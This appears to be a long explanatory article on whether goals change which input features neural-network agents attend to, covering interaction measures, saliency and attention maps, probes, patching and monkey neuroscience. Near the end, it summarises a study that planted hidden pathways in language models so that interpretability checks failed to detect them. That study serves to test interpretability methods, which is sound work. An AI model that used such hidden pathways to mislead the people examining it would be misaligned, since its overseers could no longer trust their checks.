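# Goal-conditioned perception: do objectives reshape which input features an agent attends to?

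## What does it mean for a goal to change what an agent attends to?

In goal-conditioned perception, what an agent takes from its surroundings depends on what it is trying to achieve. Psychologists have studied this in people since their discipline began. Machine learning researchers now study it in artificial neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting many numerical weights. Both groups want to know whether an agent uses different parts of a scene when its goal changes but the scene stays the same.

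In their review *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) give the example of two skiers, one who wants to find some friends and one who wants to win a slalom race. They say the two will represent the same perceptual input differently, consider different actions and find different outcomes rewarding. The claim about representation is the hardest to establish, and it does not follow from the skiers taking different routes. Suppose somebody beside the piste changes into a jacket of another colour. If the racer's line stays the same while the other skier turns to look, then jacket colour affects behaviour under one goal in a way that it doesn't under the other. An observer can find this out without knowing what goes on in either skier's head, but it doesn't establish whether the jacket also looks different to them.

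### Policies, rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes its basic loop. An agent keeps an internal state and passes it to a policy, the rule that picks an action. The environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the loop repeats. A reward is a number that scores an action taken in a given state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. In Murphy's diagram of the loop, the policy uses the goal to pick the next action, and the agent computes its reward by comparing its internal state with the goal.

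A goal-conditioned policy, usually written π(a | x, g), is a function that gives the probability of taking action a given observation x and goal g. A feature is a property of x that can vary by itself, such as an object's colour or position. When the policy is a neural network, x passes through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists between input and output are called hidden states. In a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, the hidden state also carries information from one step to the next.

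The goal can be an instruction ("pick up the red block") or a target state. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, use target states, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before it. A target state usually contains more than the goal. A photograph of a tidy kitchen, for example, shows the lighting as well as where the cups belong. Park and colleagues therefore require a good goal representation to keep everything an optimal policy needs and drop the noise. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) describes a more explicit method, a mask that marks which coordinates of the state define success, so that the learner compares the present state with the target on those coordinates alone. The policy also receives the full, unmasked state, so a designer can specify exactly what counts as success without specifying which features the trained policy will use to achieve it.

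### Goals in the input and goals in the weights

The goal g in π(a | x, g) is an input, so an experimenter can keep the network and the scene fixed, change "red" to "blue", and attribute any change in the output to that swap. Many agents have no goal input. A network that was rewarded only for touching red blocks goes after them because training shaped its weights that way, and the only way to see the effect of a different goal is to train another network and compare. This comparison is messier because the two networks start from different random weights unless the experimenter matches them, and because agents that learn by acting also collect different experience. An agent that looks for red blocks spends its training in different places from one that looks for blue blocks.

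How much weight an agent gives to the features of its latest goal can also depend on the goals it learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some agents learned two goals in sequence, each a combination of features such as a colour and a shape. The paper used Elo scores, a rating system used in chess, to measure how strongly the agents pursued each feature. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the new feature of the second goal much less than agents whose two goals had nothing in common did.

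The notation can hide this difference. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a collection of separate policies, one per goal, also fits the form of a goal-conditioned policy, because the goal selects which policy to run. Changing the goal in such a system means switching to a different network. Both cases apply to large language models, since training gives them lasting tendencies and a prompt then sets the current task.

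### A goal can change behaviour without reweighting anything

Consider a robot arm in front of two blocks, one red and one blue, which can reach left or right. Let r be +1 if the red block is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and let u give the side of the blue block in the same way. The robot's network computes a single number z, called a logit, which fixes the probability of reaching left:

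P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 means even odds, and a positive logit favours the left. Suppose now that

z = a(g)r + b(g)u

where a and b are the weights of the two features, with a = 2 and b = 0 under the goal "red", and a = 0 and b = 2 under the goal "blue". Put the red block on the left and the blue block on the right. Under "red" z is 2 and the robot reaches left with probability 0.88. Under "blue" z is −2 and the probability is 0.12. If someone then moves the red block to the right, the probability under "red" drops to 0.12, while under "blue" nothing happens at all. This is *reweighting*: a change, with the goal, in how strongly a given input feature influences the output.

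Now take a different robot, with

z = r + u + c(g)

where c is +2 under "red" and −2 under "blue". In the original scene r and u cancel out, so this robot also reaches left with probability 0.88 under "red" and 0.12 under "blue". On that scene the two robots are indistinguishable. Yet in the additive robot each feature has a weight of 1 whatever the goal is. The word "red" adds a lean to the left, which happens to be where the red block is.

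| P(left) | Reweighting robot, "red" | Reweighting robot, "blue" | Additive robot, "red" | Additive robot, "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Both right | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Blue left, red right | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The last row gives the additive robot away. With the blocks exchanged, it still leans left under "red", and picks up the blue block.

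An experiment can show that a network responds to its goal without showing that the goal changes which input features it attends to. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which a small network predicted a movement from image features and a goal. With the current state and the weights held fixed, switching to a goal from a different scene turned the predicted direction by roughly 30 to 46 degrees. The goal did not reliably make the predictions more useful for reaching it. A term like c(g), which depends only on the goal, could produce a swing of that size by itself.

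### Probabilities can mislead

The table can mislead in a second way, by making the additive robot appear to reweight the red block when it does not. Moving the red block from left to right, as between the table's first and second rows, lowers this robot's z by exactly 2 under both goals. Yet the probability of reaching left falls by 38 percentage points under "red" and only 10 under "blue", as one would expect from reweighting. The drops differ because the curve that turns logits into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, and the goal shifts the robot from one part of the curve to another.

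Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to one way of intervening on a network's internals, warn of the same effect in language models: adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where it started. They put most trust in differences between logits. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a work of statistics, has a useful name for the artefact. It calls the interaction "mechanical" when it comes purely from the shape of the curve, and "conceptual" when a coefficient really does make one effect depend on another. To tell them apart in the block example, keep u fixed and compute a difference of differences:

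[z(r = +1, red) − z(r = −1, red)] − [z(r = +1, blue) − z(r = −1, blue)]

This is 4 − 0 = 4 for the reweighting robot and 2 − 2 = 0 for the additive robot. With probabilities instead of logits, the additive robot's value is 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28.

The logit is a better scale for this purpose, but it is still a choice. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in which smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people with neither exposure, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both exposures had 43.1 times. If the two risks added, the last figure would be 30.9, and the data are statistically compatible with that. If they multiplied, it would be 221.3, and the data are not compatible with that. So there is an interaction on the multiplicative scale but no clear sign of one on the additive scale. The paper calls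 an interaction removable if some transformation of the scale makes it disappear. A reversal is not removable. For example, if a treatment on average helps men and harms women, no change of units will make the two effects agree. A change of units that preserves order also cannot turn an effect into no effect.

Evidence that a goal changes what an agent attends to is therefore stronger when it holds in any unit. Exchanging the two blocks makes the reweighting robot less likely to reach left under "red" and more likely under "blue", whichever unit is used. A feature that matters under one goal and makes no difference under the other also does so in any unit. A feature that matters somewhat more under one goal is weaker evidence, because the difference may come from the choice of unit.

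### Why a competent agent has to reweight

Changing the weights, or even the way r and u combine, cannot fix the additive robot. Suppose the scene contributes any quantity f(x), computed by a network of any size, and the goal contributes c(g), so that z = f(x) + c(g). In scene A the red block is on the left and the blue block is on the right, and in scene B they are swapped. Under the goal "red", the robot should go left in A and right in B, so z must be higher in A than in B. Since c("red") is the same in both scenes, f(A) must be greater than f(B). Under "blue", the same reasoning requires f(B) > f(A), which is a contradiction.

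An agent that does well under both goals in both scenes must therefore let the goal alter the effect of the scene. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a related notion for robots whose motors may run in reverse. It defines a set of contexts as non-overlapping if every policy without memory or access to the context does substantially worse than it could in at least one of them. These contexts differ in how actions work, whereas the two blocks involve a change of goal, but the problem is similar because the right response in one case is wrong in the other.

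The argument holds only if the agent encounters scenes in which the instruction alone doesn't determine the right action. If the red block was always on the left during training, the additive robot makes no systematic mistakes, and nothing in training pushes it to find out where the red block is. It has learned a shortcut, which means it relies on a cue that predicted the right action in training (here, the instruction itself) instead of the intended cue.

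Any network that can do two tasks with conflicting demands reweights its inputs when its goal changes, so finding one that does would not be much of a discovery. The open questions are where in the network this reweighting happens, how completely the irrelevant features lose their influence, and how reliably the effect carries over to scenes unlike those in training.

### How a goal gets into a network

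A natural guess is that one can read the answer off the wiring. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018) sets out the main options. A designer can append the goal to the input of a layer. If the layer is linear, it then computes W₁x + W₂g, so the goal adds a constant, just like c(g). Or the designer can let the goal scale each feature, as a(g) and b(g) do. A FiLM layer, short for feature-wise linear modulation, does both:

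FiLM(x) = γ(g) ⊙ x + β(g)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. As *FiLM* (2017) explains, the factors in γ can amplify a feature, reverse its sign or shut it off.

It does not follow that a network which receives its goal by addition cannot reweight. Networks put nonlinear steps between their linear ones, and a very small network shows how this helps. Let G be 1 under "red" and 0 under "blue", and take two hidden units:

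h₁ = max(0, r + 2G − 2)

h₂ = max(0, u − 2G)

Under "red", h₂ is always 0, and h₁ is 1 or 0 depending on which side the red block is on. Under "blue", h₁ is always 0, and h₂ is 1 or 0 depending on the side of the blue block. If z = 4h₁ + 4h₂ − 2, then z is 2r under "red" and 2u under "blue", as in the reweighting robot. The goal entered only by addition, but the added term pushed one of the units below its threshold.

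Multiplication still seems to help. Benad and colleagues prove that multiplicative layers can exactly represent some functions that these additive networks cannot. On held-out versions of their control tasks, their multiplicative method performed 11.5 percent better on average than a baseline that appended the context. It performed 58.1 percent better than policies trained across all contexts without any information about them, so most of the benefit comes from having that information at all.

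An agent can receive a goal and still fail to use it. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a two-armed robot whose policy takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. In two of its tasks, the instruction named one of three items, such as raisins or pretzels. When the researchers removed the FiLM layers, which use the instruction to scale and shift the visual features, the robot went for the named item 33 percent of the time, the rate expected from picking at random. The evaluations were small, with 12 trials for one task and 24 for the other, but a fall to chance in both is hard to attribute to bad luck. The researchers blame overfitting to spurious visual features.

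### Recoding and late selection

A network that reweights could do so in two ways. In the two-block example, it might compute a hidden state that holds both r and u in the same form under every goal, and multiply by a(g) and b(g) only in its last layer. This is *late selection*, in which only the read-out depends on the goal. It might instead multiply at the start, so that under "red" the hidden state holds 2r and a zero in place of the blue block's position. This is *recoding*, in which the internal representation of the input also depends on the goal. Both networks give the same z in every scene, so we cannot tell them apart from behaviour alone. We have to examine their hidden states, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from those states.

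A goal recodes the scene only if it changes the scene's contribution to the hidden states. Hidden states can differ between goals without this happening. If a layer computes W₁x + W₂g, where x is the scene and g is the goal, changing the goal changes W₂g but leaves the scene's contribution, W₁x, the same.

*Early Fusion for Goal Directed Robotic Vision* (Walsman, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) argues that a network that receives its goal early can encode less, because its early layers can drop irrelevant information instead of keeping everything that any future goal might need. Walsman and colleagues trained simulated agents to collect requested objects from a cluttered table, and compared networks that received the request before most of the visual processing with networks that received it afterwards. The early version kept its accuracy when they cut it from about 6 million parameters to about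 25,000, while the late versions got substantially worse as they shrank.

Walsman and colleagues also tried to measure how much discarding information for one request hurts performance on another. They froze a trained network and trained new final layers to serve a second request from the hidden states computed for the first. This worked about as well as the original network when the two requests were the same, but when they differed, performance fell sharply in every model, and most could not collect a single object. Walsman and colleagues conclude that the early-fusion and attention-based models had "completely removed irrelevant information", while the simplest late-fusion model kept much of it. "Completely" is too strong, because the information may still have been present in a form that the new layers could not learn to extract. The late-fusion model is also hard to compare with the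 others, since it did poorly even on the easiest version of the original task.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the order of the input affects whether a goal acts through recoding or late selection. A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text or small patches of an image, and keeps a hidden state for each. In every layer, a token takes in information from other tokens through an operation called attention. The network computes a query from the token's own hidden state, and a key and a value from the hidden state of each token it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight on that key's token. The weights add up to 1, and the token receives a mix of the values in those proportions. A query computed from the word "red" can match different patches than one computed from "blue", so a goal can select among inputs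 through attention. But a large attention weight does not by itself show influence on the output, because it measures only how much one token takes from another, and later layers may not use that information.

Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If a picture comes before the question about it, the hidden states of the picture's patches are the same whatever the question is, so all the reweighting has to happen by late selection. If the question comes first, recoding is possible, but a trained model won't necessarily do it.

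## How can such a change be measured?

The difference of differences that separated the two robots in the two-block example carries over to other networks and other measurements. It takes at least four runs, with two goals and, under each, two scenes that differ in one feature alone. Let M be whatever the experimenter records, f₁ and f₀ the two scenes, and g and g′ the two goals. The goal-by-feature interaction is

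I = [M(f₁, g) − M(f₀, g)] − [M(f₁, g′) − M(f₀, g′)]

For the robots, M was a logit, but it can also be an internal value of the network, such as one coordinate of a hidden state. An experimenter who never changes the goal learns only what the network uses in general.

### Changing one thing at a time

Changing one feature of a picture usually changes others. Moving a red block also moves its shadow and may hide something behind it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) distinguish three kinds of change to the pictures shown to a game-playing agent. A distortion, such as added noise, alters the pixels but nothing in the game. A semantics-preserving change, such as a mirror image, alters the game but keeps the concept under study. A "fat-hand" change, a term from the literature on causation, also alters something else that matters. For instance, moving a player also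 changes how far away the enemies are. The usual remedy is to average over many scenes in which everything except the chosen feature varies at random.

Instructions raise the same problem, because changing the goal also changes the words. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, kept a robot's camera images fixed and altered the instruction in five ways. They replaced a word with a synonym, replaced it with a more general term ("apple" became "fruit"), reversed a direction such as "left", named an object that appears in none of the scenes, or deleted the instruction. The synonyms measure the effect of wording. Switching "red" to "blue" is evidence about the goal only if it has a larger effect than switching "pick up" to "grasp". The absent object tests whether the noun matters, and the empty instruction shows what the robot does from visual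 habit.

Wulff and Cangelosi never altered the scene, so their design can show whether and where the instruction affects the movement, but not whether it changes how much anything in the scene influences that movement. They also scored every movement against the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly went right when told "right" would score worse, as would a confused robot.

A network might give red things more weight whenever the word "red" occurs, even when the red object isn't the goal, as in "pick up the blue block and leave the red one". A good control is to compare "put the red block on the blue one" with "put the blue block on the red one", because both sentences contain the same words and only the blocks' roles change.

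### Perturbing the picture

A saliency map shows how much each part of a picture affects the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) introduced a method for agents that play Atari video games, which replaces a small region with a blurred copy and records how much the policy changes. Let X be the original frame, A(X) a blurred copy of it, and m a mask that is highest at the chosen point and fades towards 0 around it. The altered frame is

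X′ = X ⊙ (1 − m) + A(X) ⊙ m

and the saliency of the point is

S = 0.5 ‖π(X′) − π(X)‖²

that is, half the squared distance between the policy's outputs on the two frames. Repeating this for every point gives the map.

Papers differ on what π stands for in this formula. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) uses logits, while *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) uses probabilities. The choice matters when comparing goals. The additive robot in the two-block example gives the red block the same weight whatever the goal is, and erasing that block from the left lowers its logit by 1 under both goals. But when S is computed from probabilities, it is about 0.022 under "red" and 0.005 under "blue", so comparing the two saliency maps would suggest a reweighting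 that isn't there.

Because of the squaring, S can also be the same for an object that an agent moves towards under one goal and away from under another, although such a reversal is the clearest form of reweighting. S is also computed for a region of the image rather than for a feature such as colour or position. Blurring a red block removes its colour, outline and location together.

### What happened when researchers tested saliency claims

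Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 treated a salient area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation. Only 3 came with any further experiment. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such hypotheses on agents trained to play the games Breakout and Amidar, using versions whose internal state they could edit.

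In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the whole wall shifts sideways. Atrey and colleagues found that the tunnel's saliency weakened when they shifted the wall left and strengthened when they shifted it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. These results count against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, though it may have learned something about a tunnel in one particular place.

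In Amidar, a game of crossing a board while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The agent may have used the score to track where it was in a familiar sequence of moves. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because it died early, so the score mattered to its play. But the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 for one of the three kinds of map they tried, and similarly small for the others, so a researcher could not have told from the maps alone which changes hurt the agent.

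The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby ones. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, so the experiment did not support the pattern that had seemed visible in the saliency maps.

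We cannot estimate how often such claims fail in general from two games and one training method, and the agents are old. The lasting contribution is the procedure of stating a claim so that a specific change to the scene could refute it, and then making that change. None of these tests varied the goal, so a study of goal-conditioned perception would have to run each test twice, with a different goal each time.

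### Attention weights and what to compare them with

Attention weights may look like a more direct record of what a network attends to, since the network computes them itself. For a query q, and keys kᵢ and values vᵢ at positions i, they are

Aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

and the token receives Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ. A position with weight 0.9 and value 0 adds nothing to this sum, while one with weight 0.1 and value 10 adds 1. The value at a position can also hold information from elsewhere in the picture, because earlier layers mix positions together, so a heavy weight on the red block's patch need not concern the red block.

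Mott and colleagues built an Atari agent in which the part that chooses actions receives the picture only through attention, so its attention weights are more informative than usual. They set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and found that the agent's scores on four games did not get worse. The agent could therefore do without the places it attended to least. To test whether the places it attended to more mattered, they pasted an extra fish into the game Seaquest, at a time and place that never occurred in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. When the fish did not disappear, the agent turned back and fired again. Together, the two tests link attention to behaviour better than an attention map alone could, although the fish was a single demonstration.

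In a transformer, the same operation can mask a single attention route. To block information from passing directly from the instruction to the image patches, the experimenter sets the relevant query–key scores to minus infinity, which makes those attention weights 0 and rescales the others. If the goal-by-feature interaction survives, the network doesn't need that route to reweight features. The route may still normally carry information, because information can also reach the patches through a third group of tokens. If the interaction disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the mask removes everything that travelled along the route and increases the weights on what remains.

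How much attention counts as a lot? Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, provide an instructive case. Their agents learned to cross simulated mazes, and the network received each goal g as a list of its distances φᵢ(g) from a set of landmarks aᵢ. From such a list, one can compute how far the agent's present state s is from the goal:

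d(s, g) = minᵢ [d(aᵢ, s) + φᵢ(g)]

The landmark that gives the minimum lies on the best route through any landmark. A network with attention over the landmarks could compute the minimum by putting its attention weight on that landmark. Sakib and colleagues tested whether two separately trained networks, each with 256 landmarks, did this on 4,096 state-goal pairs.

The landmark nearest the goal received 2.52 times as much attention as chance in one network and 1.85 times in the other. The landmark that the correct computation would pick received less, at 1.59 and 1.43 times chance. Picking the landmark nearest the goal doesn't require knowing where the agent is, so the above-chance attention to the correct landmark does not by itself show that the networks had partly learned to find shortest paths.

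The two are easy to confuse. If the agent can travel every path in the maze in both directions, a detour through a landmark k steps from the goal adds at most 2k steps to the shortest route, wherever the agent starts. Landmarks near the goal are therefore always nearly right, so a network that attends to them will beat chance at picking the correct one even if it ignores the agent's position.

A comparison with chance can show only that attention is related to the correct answer. Supporting a claim about a particular computation requires beating a *null baseline* that differs from that computation only in the disputed part, here the use of the agent's state. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the policy attends to the region of the goal instead, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against shortest paths. The evidence against shortest paths includes one network in which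 the route through the most attended landmark averaged 11.8 cells, slightly longer than the 11.3 for a landmark picked at random.

A suitable baseline for the red block is the attention that the same patch receives when the goal is "blue", because a brightly coloured block may attract a lot of attention under any goal.

### Reading hidden states

Attention weights and saliency maps don't show whether the goal has recoded the scene. In any network that reweights features according to the goal, activations in late enough layers respond differently to the scene under different goals, because the output does. A claim of recoding therefore has to specify a layer and, in a transformer, a group of tokens such as the image patches.

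A researcher trains a probe on the hidden states from many scenes to predict a property, such as the red block's side, and tests it on new scenes. A high score shows that the property is *decodable*, which means that some rule of the probe's form can recover it. Sakib and colleagues show that a high score doesn't require a learned representation. They trained a probe to predict distances in a maze from three descriptions of the goal: its raw coordinates, a learned representation, and a random projection, which multiplies the coordinates by random numbers and involves no learning. The probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on all three. The goal's location determines the distances in a fixed maze, so a strong enough probe can compute them from anything that identifies the goal.

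Decodable information may also have no effect on what the agent does. Sakib and colleagues trained some agents with exact distances and others with a table of random numbers that identified each goal but contained no geometry. On a large maze, the first group reached 30.0 percent of goals and the second 31.9 percent, which is well within the noise. Because the agents were trained separately, this shows that the distances were unnecessary but not that the first group ignored them. A direct test would alter the distances inside a trained agent and check whether its actions change.

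Whether an agent benefits from information also depends on the part of the network that processes it. When Sakib and colleagues let the agent use the exact distances through attention instead of appending them to its input, its success rate rose from 30.0 to 63.2 percent. With learned distances, the same change raised the success rate only from 32.2 to 36.1 percent.

Suppose a probe trained under the goal "red" can identify which side the red block is on, but fails under "blue". That information may be missing under "blue", present in a different form, or present in the same form but shifted by a constant specific to the goal. Subtracting each goal's average hidden state removes the constant. Training a second probe under "blue" then helps distinguish missing information from information in a different form.

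Projection onto a concept direction is a more limited measure that avoids fitting a classifier. The researcher takes the average hidden state μ₁ over scenes with the red block on the left and the average μ₀ over scenes with it on the right, and forms the direction v = μ₁ − μ₀. The projection of a hidden state h is

p = (v · h) / ‖v‖

and p can take the place of M in the interaction formula. If moving the block changes p by 4 under "red" and by 1 under "blue", then the block's position has a smaller effect along this direction under "blue". It may have a larger effect along another direction, which this measure would miss. That risk is greatest when the averages come from only one goal, so a fair test computes v from both, or from scenes that it does not use afterwards.

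Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of hidden states and needs no chosen feature. The researcher runs the same scenes under both goals, subtracts the average hidden state of each goal, and makes a table for each with the dot product of every pair of scenes. If K and L are the two tables,

CKA = Σ KₘₙLₘₙ / √(Σ Kₘₙ² · Σ Lₘₙ²)

This is the form for plain dot products. It gives 1 when the two goals leave the scenes in the same relative arrangement, and 0 when the arrangements have nothing in common. The subtraction keeps CKA at 1 when a goal only adds a constant, which suits a test of recoding. But CKA also stays at 1 if the goal rotates all the hidden states together, even though a later layer tuned to the old directions would then process them incorrectly. A few directions with large variation also dominate the sums, so a small change in a direction that strongly affects the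 output may barely alter CKA. In one of the two robot policies that Wulff and Cangelosi examined, reversed directions had some of the largest estimated effects on the output, while CKA changed comparatively little.

### Changing hidden states

To find out whether a network uses something in its hidden states, one has to change it there. The simplest way is to add a steering vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here v can be the average hidden state under "red" minus the average under "blue", and α sets the strength. A researcher might add v during a run with the instruction "blue" and see the robot reach left, where the red block is. The vector may have transferred the goal, or it may only have biased the robot to the left. To find out, the researcher has to swap the blocks and repeat the run, since a vector that transfers the goal should now send the robot to the right. A random vector of the same length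 is a useful baseline, because adding any large enough vector can disturb behaviour.

Activation patching puts in a hidden state from another run instead of an average. The researcher first runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, and stores the hidden states of both. The network then processes the corrupted input again, and at one layer ℓ the researcher replaces the corrupted activation with the clean one. In Wulff and Cangelosi's notation the effect is

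AcP(ℓ) = M(a_ℓ ← a_ℓ^clean) − M(a_ℓ^corrupt)

where M is a single number computed from the output. In a study of goals, "red" can be the clean instruction and "blue" the corrupted one, with the scene the same in both. The choice of tokens determines what one can learn. Patching the instruction's tokens shows where the network carries the goal, whereas patching the image patches tests whether something about the scene's own representation depends on the goal and matters later. In a model with a causal mask that receives the picture first, patching the image patches does nothing. Where it does have an effect, the researcher still has to move the red block and measure the interaction, because a goal can also leave a constant trace in the image patches.

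Each location needs another run of the network, which is expensive in a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of M with respect to every activation:

AP(ℓ) ≈ (a_ℓ^clean − a_ℓ^corrupt)ᵀ ∇M

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. In other words, it multiplies the difference between the two activations by the slope of M, as if that slope stayed the same all the way from one to the other. Take a unit that computes M = max(0, a), with a = −1 in the corrupted run and a = 2 in the clean one. Activation patching gives the true effect, which is 2. The slope at −1 is zero, so attribution patching gives 3 × 0 = 0.

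This failure is a problem for studying goals because a goal can silence a feature by pushing units below their threshold, and a researcher who relied on the approximation could miss those units entirely. The approximation's agreement with activation patching also varies widely. Wulff and Cangelosi found a correlation of 0.946 in one robot policy and 0.089 in the other. The method therefore includes checking a sample of locations with real patches.

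### Hidden states outside their normal range

Another weakness of both patching and steering is that they can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two coordinates. Suppose the hidden states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre, even though each coordinate came from a real run.

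Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods, including patching along a mean difference, move hidden states from natural ones. With each method, the altered states were further from natural states than natural states were from each other. The researchers note that some published experiments multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

Moving a hidden state outside its normal range can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, and the abnormal part v added to h satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output doesn't change. But an unusual state may also activate units that no ordinary input activates, and these may push the output towards the answer the researcher expects. The experiment then appears to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

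Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways' thresholds were just above the highest level that any test prompt reached, so the models behaved exactly as before. After an intervention, they switched the pathways off to see whether its success had depended on them. Two existing checks measure how far the altered state lies from natural states, one using its nearest neighbours and the other using the local shape of the natural states. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", both checks did worse than chance at identifying the false successes, which if anything lay closer to natural states than the genuine successes did. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the checks were slightly informative at best.

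Another measure, the Mahalanobis distance, scales each direction by how much natural states vary along it. It gave inconsistent results across Liu and Chen's models and tasks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a default threshold of 2. In a normal distribution with many dimensions, a typical point lies at a distance of roughly the square root of the number of dimensions, so without rescaling, that threshold would flag almost every ordinary state. The library labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if it has a sizeable effect, but a genuine discovery would also have one.

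Liu and Chen propose a test that holds each unit later in the network within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The test worked well when the planted pathway drove single units outside their range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

Nobody knows how common the problem is in models without planted pathways. In the unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on single units outside their range. In Qwen2.5-7B, also unaltered, the figure was about 30 percent on the verb task, using a procedure that searches for an effective direction after the researchers have ruled out the obvious ones. Searching itself seems risky, because an optimiser will use any pathway that produces the right answer. Patching in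 a whole hidden state from a real run is safer at that position, but the combination of that state with the rest of the run may still be new to the network.

### How much evidence each claim needs

The table lists the minimum evidence that would support each claim about a network that takes its goal as an input. "Rewording" means phrasing the same goal differently.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What falls short |
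|---|---|---|
| Behaviour depends on the goal | The scene stays fixed, and a change of goal alters the output more than a rewording does | A single successful run under each goal |
| The goal reweights a feature | Moving or changing the feature has a different effect on the logits under each goal, ideally a reversed effect or none under one of them, with the same objects named in both instructions | Saliency or attention maps that look different |
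| The goal recodes the scene | At a named layer and group of tokens, the same change of scene alters the hidden states differently under each goal, beyond a constant shift and beyond the effect of rewording | A probe that succeeds under both goals, or hidden states that differ between goals on one scene |
| The network makes causal use of the recoding | Patching the scene's hidden states from one goal's run into the other's carries over the feature's influence as well, in several scenes, with states close to the normal range and a random change of equal size as a baseline | A decodable feature, a low CKA, or a steering vector that works in one scene |

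## How does a network read a different fact from the same input when its task changes?

The cleanest way to study this is to keep the input the same and change only the task cue. Neuroscientists have done this with monkeys, rats and recurrent networks trained on the same problems, and the design also works for language models if written facts replace the pictures. Any subject that does both tasks well must reweight its input, for the same reason that ruled out the additive robot, but these experiments can show where the irrelevant information loses its effect.

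### Judging the colour or the motion of the same dots

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to watch a cloud of moving red and green dots and answer by looking at one of two targets. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. The strength of both signals varied randomly from trial to trial. The monkeys' choices depended strongly on the cued feature and only weakly on the other.

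Meanwhile the researchers recorded neural activity in and around the frontal eye field, a region of the prefrontal cortex that helps select and carry out eye movements. They collected 388 recordings of single neurons and 1,014 of small groups. A typical neuron responded to several things at once, such as the coming choice, the task and the strength of the motion, so looking at neurons one by one explained little. Mante and colleagues instead treated the activity of the whole population at each moment as one point in a space with a coordinate for each recording. They then used regression to find the directions, or axes, along which this point moved with the choice, motion, colour and task. Most of the recordings came from separate sessions, so each point combines activity from many days.

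In the recordings, motion shifted the prefrontal population's activity a comparable distance along the motion axis whether or not it mattered for the task. This did not fit the widespread view that the brain filters out an irrelevant feature early, in its sensory areas, so that little of it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Strong motion produced a larger deflection when the monkey was judging colour than medium motion did when it was judging motion, yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the choice, while the medium motion had a large one. The size of the signal in the prefrontal cortex therefore can't be what determines whether the monkey uses it.

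This looks like late selection, because the momentary input appears in much the same form under both tasks. The evidence is weaker for colour in one of the two monkeys. In that monkey, the colour signal lay almost along the choice axis, and Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour.

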